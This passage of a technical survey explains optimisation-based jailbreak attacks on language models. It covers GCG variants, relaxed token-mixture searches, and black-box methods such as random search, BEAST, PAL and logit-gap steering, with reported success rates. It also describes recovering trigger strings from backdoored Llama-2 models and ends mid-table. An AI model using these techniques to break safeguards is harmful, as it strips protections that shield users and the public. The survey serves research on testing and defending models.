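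Momentum made little difference for single requests. On Vicuna-7B, with success judged by a list of refusal phrases, momentum of μ = 0.6 raised the success rate after 20 steps from 75% to 76%. The gain was larger when one suffix was optimised for many requests in turn, with each gradient computed from only one request. The average success rate then rose from 38.1% to 48.6%. However, the evidence for this gain is weak, because each method was run only five times and the results with momentum had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between runs. On Mistral-7B, the average rose from 58.7% to 61.9%.

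Xu and colleagues argue that GCG's ranking confuses direction with distance. In the example, A has a better estimate than B only because it is further away. The cosine of the angle between a swap and the downhill direction, −g, measures direction alone:

cos θ = −g · (eᵥ − eᵤ) / (‖g‖ ‖eᵥ − eᵤ‖)

The cosine is 0.95 for B and 0.89 for A. TAO-Attack first keeps the k tokens with the highest cosine at each position. It then samples from these, favouring tokens with a larger predicted drop in the loss. Without this preference, the search might often test tokens that lie in the right direction but are too close to the current token to change the loss much.

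With k = 1, only B would survive the first cut. With k = 2, both would survive, and a random draw at temperature 1 would have a 62% chance of selecting A. Filtering by direction first therefore helps only if the first cut is strict, as it would be with a shortlist of a few hundred tokens from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Even then, a good direction doesn't guarantee a lower loss, because the loss surface can curve in any direction.

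Xu and colleagues report that the new ranking raised success rates and reduced the number of steps when they tested it separately. Their main comparison can't isolate the ranking's effect, because TAO-Attack also uses a different loss, which penalises refusals, and because both TAO-Attack and the earlier I-GCG reach 100% success on all three open models, as judged by a language model.

### Changing several tokens in one step

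GCG changes one token per step, even when it has found several swaps that lower the loss. Combining them is risky because the effect of one swap depends on the other tokens. Two swaps that each lower the loss may work no better together than one alone, for example if both add the same missing cue.

I-GCG, from *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2024), tests combinations of token swaps. It takes the seven best candidates of a GCG step and merges them cumulatively, giving one string with the best swap, another with the best two, and so on up to all seven. If two swaps change the same position, the later one replaces the earlier. I-GCG then computes the loss for each merged string and keeps the string with the lowest loss for the next step. The number of changes can therefore vary from step to step, and choosing it adds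 only about seven evaluations to the several hundred already needed.

In a test with 50 requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, this rule alone raised the success rate from 54% to 72% and reduced the average number of steps from 510 to 418. Responses were checked against a list of refusal phrases, then by GPT-3.5, then by a person. The full I-GCG method reached 100%, but it also changed the target text and started from a suffix that had worked on another request. Starting from such a suffix, without the other changes, cut the average to 64 steps, not counting the work of finding that suffix.

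In *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2024) avoid the extra evaluations and also choose positions more carefully. They found that the winning swaps in GCG usually replaced tokens for which eᵤ · g was positive. The formula for the estimate suggests why. A swap's estimated change is eᵥ · g − eᵤ · g, so a large positive eᵤ · g makes every replacement at that position look better. GCG ignores this term because it ranks the tokens at each position separately and then picks the position at random.

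The MAGIC method changes only the positions where the term is positive. If there are j such positions, each candidate changes about √j of them at once, for example four of 16. The search tests those four swaps only together, so it can lose a good swap that appeared alongside a bad one. MAGIC was still up to 1.5 times as fast as GCG. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, it succeeded on 74% of 50 requests, against 72% for I-GCG's update rule under the same kind of three-stage judging, a difference of one request.

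### Making each step cheaper

A default GCG run of 500 steps takes tens of minutes for one request, according to Zhang and Wei. Most of that time goes into running the model on the candidates. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues reduce it with a small "draft" model in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024). The draft model scores all the candidates, and the target model scores a small sample of them. Comparing the two sets of scores on this sample gives an agreement score, α. The target model then evaluates only the candidates that the draft model ranked highest, and their number is

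(1 − α) · B / R

where B is the size of the full batch and R is a constant, which the researchers set to 8. With GPT-2 as the draft model, the average agreement was 0.45. For a batch of 512, the target model would therefore evaluate about 35 candidates in addition to the sample. If the models did not agree at all, it would evaluate 64.

The number adjusts at every step because a small model may be a more reliable guide to some batches than to others. The draft model may discard the best candidate, but this does not seem to have done much harm. In the comparison by Jia and colleagues on Llama-2-7B-Chat, probe sampling succeeded on 56% of the requests and GCG on 54%, again a difference of one request.

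*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* removes the backward pass instead. It uses a fitted linear formula to predict the gradient from the model's hidden state, the vector that an intermediate layer produces during the forward pass. An attack can therefore also stop the forward pass at that layer. The formula needs new training data for each model, objective and type of prompt. In a single-step attack that changes the embeddings directly, it increased successful attacks per second by 532%, although a smaller share of attempts succeeded.

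GCG would gain much less from predicting the gradient instead of computing it. If a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, the gradient accounts for less than 1% of the compute in a step that also evaluates 512 candidates. Prediction would save a larger share in a search that evaluates fewer candidates, but with a less accurate gradient, a short list of candidates is more likely to miss the best token.

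## What is gained by optimising mixtures of tokens?

GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist tokens, because a real token cannot be changed by a small amount. Continuous relaxation lets each position hold a mixture of tokens during the search. The proportions can change gradually, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust every position at once. However, a mixture cannot be entered as text, so the search must eventually convert it into real tokens, which can make the attack fail.

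### Weighted averages of embeddings

Each position holds a vector p with one weight for every token in the vocabulary. The weights cannot be negative, and they sum to 1. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, feed the model the weighted average of the token embeddings:

e(p) = Σᵥ pᵥeᵥ

If one token has all the weight, the mixture is that token's embedding. For 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the search adjusts 640,000 weights, one for each token at each position.

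The derivative of the loss with respect to pᵥ is eᵥ · g, which GCG also uses to rank replacements. A relaxed search shifts weight towards the tokens with the lowest derivatives instead of testing them one by one. Each step therefore takes one forward and one backward pass, and usually another forward pass to check the rounded tokens. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) reports 28.2 steps per second for its relaxed method and 0.3 for GCG, although attacking 25 requests in parallel raised the first figure.

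### The rounding problem

Suppose a one-token prefix has to force the next token to be "Maple", embeddings have one dimension, and the loss at a point x is 0.2 + 4x².

| Input | Embedding | Loss | Probability of "Maple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | −1 | 4.2 | 1.5% |
| Token B | 1 | 4.2 | 1.5% |
| Token C | 0.6 | 1.64 | 19% |
| Half A, half B | 0 | 0.2 | 82% |

The half-and-half mixture has the lowest possible loss and a gradient of zero, so gradient descent stays there. Rounding to the token with the most weight gives A or B, and the probability of "Maple" falls from 82% to 1.5%. Token C would have been the best choice, but the mixture gives it no weight.

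Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, saw the same thing on real models, where the loss rose sharply after rounding because the optimised vectors usually spread their weight over many tokens. Attacks that optimise the embeddings directly, without treating them as mixtures, have this problem too. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, jailbroke four models by slightly changing the embeddings of a request's own words. The nearest token to each changed embedding was still the original word, so rounding would restore the original request.

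Making the optimised embedding less sensitive to small errors may not be enough for the attack to survive rounding to real tokens. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) tried this by adding random noise during optimisation, but the rounding error was still larger than the attack could tolerate.

### Early ways back to real tokens

Guo and colleagues built GBDA, short for gradient-based distributional attack, to rewrite texts so that classifiers would mislabel them. GBDA learns a score Θᵥ for each token at each position. At every step it adds random noise gᵥ, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and computes the weights

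pᵥ = exp((Θᵥ + gᵥ)/T) / Σⱼ exp((Θⱼ + gⱼ)/T)

This is the Gumbel-softmax. When the temperature T is low, almost all the weight goes to one randomly chosen token, so the input is close to a real prompt. After optimising, GBDA samples real tokens according to the learned scores and tests the results until one works. The attack cut the accuracy of BERT, an early language model, on a news-topic task from 95.1% to 2.5%.

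The noise makes each sample nearly pure, but Geisler and colleagues point out that it does not push the scores themselves towards one token. The search can therefore end with many plausible tokens per position but few good combinations of them. *Direct Prompt Optimization with Continuous Representations* (Wang, Wang and Shang, 2025) adds that GBDA minimises the average loss over all the prompts it might sample, whereas an attacker needs only one good prompt.

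In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) adapted an idea from feature visualisation for image classifiers. Their method, "prompt generation", optimises the input embeddings directly to maximise the probability of a chosen completion, such as the single token " girl". Most of the embedding space lies between tokens, so the method combines regularisation with an explicit pull towards real embeddings. They wanted to learn what a model associates with a word, and the resulting inputs did not need to be natural text. They call the method reliable but give no success rates. The post is better known for the odd tokens they found while clustering the embeddings.

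PEZ, from Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, rounds at every step. It keeps a continuous embedding P for each position, finds the nearest real embedding P′, and computes the gradient there. It then applies that gradient to P:

P ← P − γ∇L(P′)

where γ is the step size. The continuous copy lets small steps accumulate. Suppose that two tokens lie at 0 and 1 and that each step moves 0.1 to the right. A method that starts at 0 and continues from the rounded position will return to 0 every time. PEZ's copy reaches 0.6 after six steps, and the nearest token is then the one at 1.

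PEZ measures the loss only on real tokens, so a good mixture can't mislead it. It can still switch to a worse token, because it changes tokens whenever P crosses a boundary, without checking whether the new one is better. Wen and colleagues used it to find prompts for image generators. Its eight-token prompts reproduced target images about as faithfully as a captioning tool's prompts of around 77 tokens. However, *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) reports that PEZ underperformed on jailbreaks.

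### Projected gradient descent

Geisler and colleagues optimise the weights directly, without the Gumbel-softmax. Their method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves the result back to an allowed mixture. If X contains the weights for all positions and α is the step size, the update is

X ← Π_entropy(Π_simplex(X − α∇L(X)))

The first projection, Π_simplex, finds the closest vector of valid weights. It subtracts the same number from every weight and sets any negative results to zero, choosing the number so that the rest sum to 1. For example, (0.8, 0.4, −0.1) becomes (0.7, 0.3, 0) after subtracting 0.1. The projection removes many tokens from the mixture.

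The second projection, Π_entropy, limits how mixed the vector can be, using the Gini index, 1 − Σᵥpᵥ². The index is 0 for a single token and 0.5 for an even mixture of two. If the index exceeds the limit, Π_entropy moves the weights away from an even split and repeats the first projection if necessary. With a limit of 0.18, a 60:40 mixture becomes 90:10.

In the "Maple" example, this limit would rule out the half-and-half mixture. The best remaining mixture of A and B is 90:10, with a loss of 2.76. A mixture of 90% C and 10% A has a lower loss, 0.97, and rounds to C, the best real token. The limit makes the relaxed problem more like the real one, although gradient descent may still fail to find the best mixture.

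After each update, PGD picks the token with the most weight at every position, measures the true loss of the resulting string, and keeps the best string found so far. If the search stalls, it restarts from that best string. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), which reuses PGD with a different objective, also converts the chosen tokens to text and tokenises that text again.

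Geisler and colleagues tested PGD with suffixes on Vicuna-7B. After 60 seconds per request, the attack success rate, measured with a list of refusal phrases, was 87% for PGD, 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. The entropy limit lowered the average loss from 0.085 to 0.078, but each figure had a standard error of about 0.01, so the limit may not have contributed much. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of the gain over GBDA to optimising the weights directly.

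Hu and colleagues give a likely reason. When a method computes weights with a softmax, the gradient for a token's score is proportional to the token's current weight. Once a token's weight has fallen almost to zero, its score therefore barely changes, even if the token would now be a good choice. In PGD, a token with zero weight can regain weight after one large gradient step.

### Removing tokens as the target gets closer

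Hu and colleagues' own method, adaptive dense-to-sparse optimisation (ADC), starts with broad mixtures and narrows them as the model gets more of the target string right. For the weights z at one position, each step is

v ← 0.99v + ∇L(z)

z ← top_S(z − 10v)

Here v is the momentum. The function top_S keeps the S largest entries, sets the others and any negative values to (almost exactly) zero, and rescales the rest to sum to 1. The limit S depends on the number of target tokens that the model currently predicts wrongly:

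S = exp(number of wrong target tokens)

With ten wrong tokens, S is about 22,000, which hardly restricts the mixture. With three, S is 20, and with none, S is 1, so every position holds a single token. When S is not a whole number, positions get different limits. If S is 1.2 and there are 20 positions, four of them may mix two tokens and the other 16 hold one each.

This schedule suits long targets better than single tokens. With one target token, S can only be 2.7 or 1, so the search would never use broad mixtures. Hu and colleagues also write S = exp(loss) at one point, which would leave the search almost unrestricted at the start if the single target token were unlikely.

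Gradual narrowing made jailbreaks of Llama-2-7B-Chat much more successful, as judged by HarmBench's classifier. Fixed limits of one, two and three tokens per position gave success rates of 29%, 62% and 0%, while the adaptive limit gave 96%. Without momentum, the rate was 4%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the gradient at any one point is not very informative when most weights are zero, and that momentum makes up for this by using past gradients.

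ADC runs 16 searches from different random mixtures, for up to 5,000 steps each. A variant called ADC+ runs eight searches, and if none succeeds, it rounds the best result and improves it with 100 steps of GCG. The table shows how often each method made the model produce the exact target string, across 574 harmful strings.

| Model | GCG | ADC | ADC+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 41.3% | 32.6% | 75.4% |
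| Vicuna-7B | 90.6% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | 52.4% | 92.9% | 98.4% |

ADC's maximum compute was 93% of GCG's, and ADC+'s was 67%. On Llama-2, the relaxed search did worse than GCG but gave GCG a much better starting point than usual. Optimising mixtures seems to have led to a promising region on that model, but not to the right tokens.

### Multiplying weights instead of projecting them

Exponentiated gradient descent needs no projection to keep the weights valid. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, update each weight by multiplication:

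pᵥ ← pᵥ exp(−η ∂L/∂pᵥ) / Z

where η is the learning rate and Z makes the weights at that position sum to 1. Positive weights stay positive. A very small weight can grow by the same percentage as a large one, which avoids the softmax problem described by Hu and colleagues.

Biswas and colleagues prove that the basic method converges to a point where the gradient is zero, provided the loss is smooth enough. This does not solve the rounding problem, because the gradient is also zero at the half-and-half mixture in the example. The proof also does not cover the version they tested, which uses the Adam optimiser.

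They add two terms to the loss to favour purer mixtures. One is the negative logarithm of the largest weight at each position, which falls as that weight grows. The other is an entropy term, but with the sign given in the paper it would reward more evenly spread weights. Together, the terms still made the mixtures purer. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) used a gradually increasing entropy penalty to attack models that score reasoning steps. One model's score rose from 0.237 to 0.954, while another's fell from 0.658 to 0.437, below its level without any adversarial tokens.

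In tests with 20-token suffixes on 200 harmful requests, exponentiated gradient descent succeeded on 20.5% with Llama-2, against 13.5% for GCG and 8.5% for PGD. On Mistral-7B the figures were 60%, 49.5% and 46%. A response counted as a success only if both a Llama-3-based judge and a separate harm-scoring model rated it harmful. The comparison with PGD is weak evidence because Biswas and colleagues had to write their own version of it. All methods ran for the same number of steps, which favours GCG because each of its steps takes far more computation.

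### Why the early methods lost to GCG

In Zou and colleagues' tests, GBDA and PEZ were the two methods that never produced an exact string. Both followed the gradient without comparing candidate strings of real tokens. GCG's gradient is no more accurate, but GCG finds the gradient's mistakes by testing real strings. PGD, ADC and exponentiated gradient descent narrowed the gap with GCG by checking the rounded mixtures throughout the search and by keeping the mixtures close to real tokens.

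Wang and colleagues tested the value of such checks more directly. Their method, SGCG, keeps a continuous distribution over tokens but always runs the model on one real prompt drawn from it. It changes the distribution at one position, draws a new token there, and accepts the change only if the measured loss falls. The distribution preserves information from earlier gradients, which GCG discards.

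One experiment compared SGCG with GCG at forcing one random token. On Vicuna, the average loss was 0.022 for SGCG and 0.310 for GCG, which correspond to target probabilities of about 98% and 73%. Both methods succeeded every time, so the difference would matter mainly when the model samples its answer. On Llama-2, the losses were almost equal, at 0.043 for SGCG and 0.041 for GCG. A method that rounded to the nearest embedding after each step, without checking for improvement, forced the token in 80% of cases on Vicuna and in none on Llama-2. When the target was three random tokens, SGCG got 52% of the tokens right on Vicuna and GCG got 46%.

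Accepting only improvements is not always best. In a related test, Wang and colleagues optimised prompts for classifying reviews. Dropping the improvements-only rule cut accuracy from 88% to 75% on one set of film reviews but raised it from 72% to 74% on another.

Changing the model's weights, which are already continuous, can smooth the problem without mixing tokens. In *Functional Homotopy*, Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the model until a starting string works, saving versions along the way. They then go back through these versions towards the original model, repairing the string at each stage with random token swaps. This raised success rates on Llama-2 and Llama-3 by 20% to 30% over existing methods.

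With equal compute, the newer relaxations, PGD and ADC, roughly match GCG. In *Claudini*'s tests on random targets, with 15 optimised tokens as the only input, the loss averaged over five models was 4.43 for GCG, 4.44 for PGD and 4.47 for ADC, and about 11 for both GBDA and PEZ. Results differed widely between models. ADC reached a loss of 0.27 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 1.78 for GCG, but did worse on Llama-2-7B, with 6.63 compared with 4.15 for GCG. The strongest methods that AI agents designed for this task were built on ADC.

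## How do attacks work from output logits alone?

Without a model's weights, an attacker cannot compute gradients, but can still use output scores to tell which of two candidate prefixes makes the target token more likely. A search can therefore propose changes at random, or with the help of another model, and keep the ones that raise the target token's probability. In 2024, searches of this kind jailbroke several commercial models, usually in combination with a handwritten prompt. They are harder to run today because neither Anthropic's API nor OpenAI's latest reasoning models return the necessary scores. Researchers tested these methods with the optimised tokens after the user's request, as a suffix, but most would need little change to search for a prefix.

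### What the search tries to lower

Suppose a model can choose between only two tokens. The target, "Maple", has a logit of 2, and its rival, "Yes", has a logit of 5. The logit gap is 3, and the token-forcing loss is

L = log(1 + e^gap) = log(1 + e³) ≈ 3.05

This gives "Maple" a probability of about 5%. A change that moves the gap to −1 lowers the loss to 0.31 and raises the probability to 73%.

With two tokens, a smaller gap always means a smaller loss, so both measures rank candidates in the same order. A real vocabulary has thousands of competitors, and the loss (also called cross-entropy) depends on all of them:

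L = log(1 + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − zₜ)), summed over every token j except the target t

The gap depends only on the strongest competitor. The two measures can therefore disagree when one candidate prefix leaves a single strong competitor and another leaves many weaker ones, as in this invented example:

| Prefix | Competitors | Logit gap | Loss | Probability of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | One, with a logit 1 above the target's | 1 | 1.31 | 27% |
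| Q | Ten, each with a logit 0.1 below the target's | −0.1 | 2.31 | 10% |

Minimising the loss selects P, while minimising the gap selects Q. Under greedy decoding, only Q forces the target. When sampling at temperature 1, the model produces the target almost three times as often with P as with Q.

The margin loss is a version of the gap that stops at zero:

L_margin = max(0, gap + m)

Here m is the lead the attacker wants the target to have. While the target is behind, the margin loss ranks candidates exactly as the gap does. Candidates that give the target a lead of m or more all score zero, so the search can't distinguish a lead of m from a larger one. This helps with long target strings, because the search stops trying to improve tokens that already lead by m and works on the ones that are still wrong.

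*PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) borrows the margin loss from attacks on image classifiers. It sets m to 1 for OpenAI's models, whose scores vary slightly between identical queries, and to 0.001 for other models. Adding this loss to GCG, along with other changes, raised the share of requests for which Llama-2-7B produced the exact target string from 56% to 80%. Most of this gain came from a change to the target string. Llama-2-7B strongly tends to begin its answers with a space token, and putting that token at the start of the target string was enough to raise the rate to 76%. The choice between two tokenisations of a target word can therefore matter more than the choice of loss.

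### Random search

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, maximised the log-probability of a single target token, usually "Sure", at the start of the response. Their search works as follows:

1. Put a suffix of 25 tokens after the request.
2. Replace a few neighbouring tokens at a random position in the suffix.
3. Run the model and read the target's log-probability.
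4. Keep the change if the log-probability rose, and undo it otherwise.

The search repeats the last three steps up to 10,000 times, and it can restart from scratch up to ten times. Suppose the target is "Maple", with a log-probability of −8. The search would undo a change that lowered this to −8.6 but keep one that raised it to −7.1. The next change would then have to raise it above −7.1.

Random search works even though most random changes make the prefix worse, because it can keep any change that is an improvement. A step of GCG tests 512 candidates and makes only the best change. With the same 512 forward passes, random search may find several small improvements in a row.

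Sitawarin and colleagues measured what gradients contribute by removing them from their improved version of GCG. After 1,000 steps on Llama-2-7B, the attack elicited the exact target string for 94% of requests with gradients and 78% with random candidates. Ordinary GCG reached 56%, but its target lacked the initial space token, which made it harder to force, so the lower score does not show that random candidates are better than gradients.

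#### How many tokens to use

Andriushchenko and colleagues chose a 25-token suffix after trying different lengths on Gemma-7B with 1,000 iterations each. Both shorter and longer suffixes gave "Sure" a lower average log-probability. Longer suffixes allow more options, so the best long one should be at least roughly as good as the best short one, but the search was apparently less effective at finding it. The result applies to one model and a small search budget, and a longer run might favour a longer suffix.

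With very long suffixes of 60 tokens, the model also often answered an unrelated request, so the search could force "Sure" and still fail as a jailbreak. This length had the lowest attack success rate in the test, although its average log-probability for "Sure" was not the lowest.

#### What the search added to the prompt

The attack placed the suffix after a long handwritten prompt that told the model how to begin its answer and which phrases to avoid. Andriushchenko and colleagues also used "self-transfer", which starts the suffix search for a difficult request from a suffix that already worked on an easier one. The table shows success rates on 50 harmful requests. GPT-4 judged the responses, and only those it scored 10 out of 10 counted as successes.

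| Model | Prompt alone | Prompt and random search | With self-transfer as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | not reported | 96% |
| GPT-4o, customised prompt | 72% | not reported | 100% |

The search was necessary on the two Llama models, where the prompt alone never worked. On other models the prompt accounted for most of the success, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo it worked every time without any search. The prompt's effect was clearest on R2D2, a model that its developers had trained to resist GCG. The usual prompt with random search and self-transfer succeeded on 12% of requests. A different prompt, containing an example for the model to imitate, succeeded on 90% without a search and on 100% with one.

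Self-transfer also saved time. On Llama-3-8B, 4,000 iterations took about 21 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, but most requests needed fewer than 200 iterations when the search started from a good suffix.

#### Noisy scores

When Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, the log-probability of the first token varied, even at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed. This noise can mislead a search that keeps whichever suffix measures better. Suppose the current suffix gives the target a true log-probability of −3.0 but was measured at −2.7. The search will probably reject a new suffix with a true value of −2.8, even though it is better. Measuring the current suffix again would correct the error but require another query. The attack still worked well on the GPT-4 models.

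#### Narrowing the vocabulary

Random search is more efficient when the attacker can first rule out most tokens. Andriushchenko and colleagues showed this in a contest to find hidden triggers in five versions of Llama-2-7B. The organisers had poisoned each model's training data so that a secret string of 5 to 15 tokens would switch off its refusals. A trigger's tokens appear unusually often in such data, so the researchers expected their embeddings to have changed more than those of other tokens. They compared the five models' embeddings and narrowed the vocabulary of 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates for four models and 480 for the fifth.

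Random search over these candidates then found five-token triggers that won the contest. Comparing embeddings required the models' weights, but the search used only scores from a separate model that rated the safety of the responses.

### Beam search

An attacker can also use the target model's own predictions to limit which tokens to try. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) introduces BEAST, which builds a suffix from left to right while keeping k₁ candidate versions, called the beam. For each string in the beam, BEAST samples k₂ likely next tokens from the model's predictions. It then scores all k₁ × k₂ extended strings by how probable they make the target string and keeps the best k₁ as the next beam.

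If k₁ and k₂ are both 10, each additional token requires 100 evaluations, and a 20-token suffix requires 1,900 after the first token. *ADAPT* (2026), a study that adapts prompt optimisation to feature visualisation, points out that a single forward pass gives both a candidate's score and the predictions needed to extend it.

Unlike GCG and random search, BEAST and the greedy back-generation of Bhargava and colleagues never change a token after adding it. BEAST keeps several strings, which gives it some protection against a bad early choice, since a string that ranks fifth after three tokens may rank first after ten.

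Sampling likely tokens keeps the suffix fairly readable but excludes many tokens that might work. For example, to make a model answer "Maple" to a question about the sky, the most useful words may be ones that rarely follow such a question. Larger values of k₂ make these words more likely to be sampled, but require more evaluations and produce less natural text.

On Vicuna-7B, BEAST succeeded on 66% of requests after 10 seconds, 89% after a minute and 98% after 2.65 minutes. The gradient-based method it was compared with took over an hour to reach 70%, but that method was designed to write readable text and was not GCG. The evaluation checked five sampled responses per prompt against a list of refusal phrases. This test is lenient because a useless answer can also lack those phrases.

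BEAST needs more access than random search because it uses the model's next-token scores partway through the user's message. A chat API normally ends the user's turn and returns scores only for the model's reply, so an attacker would have to run the model locally or use an API that continues raw text.

### A second model as a guide

An attacker who can't get gradients from the target model can get them from an open model that may react in a similar way. PAL, the method of Sitawarin and colleagues, uses such a "proxy" to choose which suffixes are worth testing on the target. Each step runs as follows:

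1. Compute gradients on the proxy and sample 128 candidates from the resulting shortlists, as GCG does.
2. Run the proxy on these candidates and keep the 32 with the lowest loss.
3. Query the target model with those 32 and keep the best according to the target's scores.
4. Optionally, train the proxy on the target's responses so that the two models become more alike.

The proxy can waste queries by producing poor candidates, but it cannot make the search choose a candidate that scores worse on the target. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* combines a proxy with queries in much the same way.

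With Vicuna-7B as the proxy and at most 25,000 queries per request, PAL made Llama-2-7B produce the exact target string for 38% of 50 requests. A version that picked candidates at random did so for 10%. Two researchers who read the responses judged 48% of PAL's attacks and 26% of the random version's to be successful jailbreaks. These figures are for PAL without the optional training, which helped on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on Llama-2-7B.

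The proxy's guidance is not fully understood. Without training, the proxy's loss on the best suffixes tended to rise or level off as the target's loss fell. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that the two losses agree for ordinary candidates and diverge only for the best ones. If so, a proxy could be useful for discarding bad candidates but unreliable for choosing the best of the good ones.

#### Recovering a hidden score

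OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at the time, and "Sure" was usually not among them. Sitawarin and colleagues got around this by using the API's logit bias option. They queried the model once normally and once with a constant b added to the target's logit, which pushed the target into the top five. The target's original log-probability is then

log pₜ = log p′ₜ − log p′₁ + log p₁ − b

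where p₁ is the probability of the model's top choice in the normal query, and p′ₜ and p′₁ are the probabilities of the target and of that same top choice in the biased query.

In the example with logits of 2 and 5, the normal query shows only that "Yes" has a log-probability of −0.049. A bias of 5 raises the logit of "Maple" to 7, so the second query gives −0.127 for "Maple" and −2.127 for "Yes". The formula then gives "Maple" an unbiased log-probability of −0.127 + 2.127 − 0.049 − 5 ≈ −3.05, which matches the loss of 3.05 calculated directly. An attacker who needs only the logit gap can skip the normal query, because "Maple" leads by 2 in the biased query and subtracting the bias puts it 3 behind.

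This takes many queries when the target is long, but not when it is a single token. With two queries per target token, 18 tokens in a typical target and 32 candidates per step, 25,000 queries would last 21 steps. PAL saves queries by dropping a candidate as soon as the model's top choice differs from the next target token.

A successful attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost between $0.24 and $0.88 on average, depending on the model version and whether the proxy was trained. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that OpenAI later changed its API so that the bias no longer affects the returned log-probabilities. Both PAL and *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* had relied on this effect.

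### Measuring the refusal–affirmation gap

*Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025; accepted for NeurIPS 2026) uses the refusal–affirmation gap to measure how firmly a model refuses, then searches for suffixes that close it. At the first position of the response, this gap is the highest logit on a list of tokens that typically begin a refusal minus the highest logit on a list of tokens that typically begin a compliant answer.

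The table shows the median gap over 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, before and after instruction tuning and safety training.

| Model | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.8 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.8 | 12.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 14.8 |

A gap of 12.7 means the most likely refusing token is about 330,000 times as probable as the most likely complying one. The tuned model had the larger gap on at least 97.5% of requests in each family. Li and Liu gave the base models the same chat template as the tuned ones, so the inputs were identical, but the format may be unfamiliar to a base model.

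The size of the gap depends heavily on the two lists. In a check on 100 requests, adding synonyms changed nothing, but cutting each list to three tokens lowered Llama-3.2-1B's mean gap from 12.7 to −0.3. Li and Liu therefore advise against comparing gaps between models with different tokenisers. The gap also excludes every token on neither list. If a suffix closes the gap but a quotation mark has the highest logit, the model will start its answer with it. This is probably uncommon on unmodified requests, since the first token came from the refusal list in 92% to 99% of cases.

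#### How the search scores a token

The method first discards tokens that the model considers very unlikely as a continuation of the request. It then appends each remaining token, runs the model, and scores the token on how the logits change. If ΔR, ΔA and ΔN are the changes in the highest refusing, complying and neutral logits, the score is

F = (ΔA − ΔR) − (ΔR − ΔN) + ΔA

The first term is the reduction in the gap. The second is a rough substitute for the penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier version during training, and the third is a substitute for the reward that the training maximises. These weights are the ones Li and Liu used in their experiments, and with them the formula simplifies to

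F = 2(ΔA − ΔR) + ΔN

The score is therefore twice the reduction in the gap plus the change in the neutral logit, and the two substitutes add little information.

The simplest search takes tokens in order of their scores until the scores add up to the original gap. If the neutral logit does not change, the scores reach that total when the gap is only half closed, because each score counts the reduction twice. Adding up scores also assumes that a token has the same effect after other tokens as it does alone. The correlation between a token's initial score and its actual effect inside a suffix was 0.60 for Gemma, 0.42 for Llama and only 0.11 for Qwen.

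Li and Liu deal with this by working with longer pieces and testing whole strings. One version of the search collects short affirmative phrases that the model itself might write, and the other combines several tokens into one piece before scoring. Each version tries all 120 orders of its five best pieces and keeps the best order under each of three measures. Joining those three strings gives a fourth, so the two versions together produce eight suffixes for each model family. Each suffix ends with a stock affirmative opening, and most read naturally enough to pass a perplexity filter.

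The score made a modest difference. Li and Liu compared suffixes built from the highest-scoring tokens with suffixes built from random tokens that had passed the same filter. On Llama-3.2-1B, the high-scoring suffixes succeeded on 50% of requests and the random ones on 40%. The rates were 40% and 38% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 10% and 11% on Gemma-2B.

#### Cost

Finding all eight suffixes takes computation equal to about 26,000 forward passes, or two minutes on one A100. Li and Liu's most favourable comparison is with a single GCG search for a suffix that works on many requests, which they estimate takes 3.25 million forward passes, about 125 times as much. For their own controls they used a lighter version of GCG that needs about 64,000 passes per suffix, about two and a half times as much as finding all eight of their suffixes. The seven of these runs that they added for each model family took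 about 17 times as much in total.

#### Success with one try and with eight

Li and Liu found the suffixes on the smallest model in each family and used them unchanged on 13 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They counted a request as a success if any of the eight suffixes worked, and the attack succeeded on 38% to 96% of requests, depending on the model and benchmark. A suffix worked only if the judge, a version of Qwen2.5-7B without safety training, classified the response as compliant and on topic.

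Li and Liu also tested two controls, random strings and GCG suffixes, each followed by a stock affirmative opening, and gave these eight tries too. The table shows success rates on AdvBench for five of the models. The single logit-gap suffix is built from phrases.

| Model | Random, 1 try | GCG, 1 try | Logit gap, 1 try | Random, 8 tries | GCG, 8 tries | Logit gap, 8 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
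| Llama-3.2-1B | 67.5% | 66.0% | 63.3% | 88.7% | 86.9% | 91.3% |
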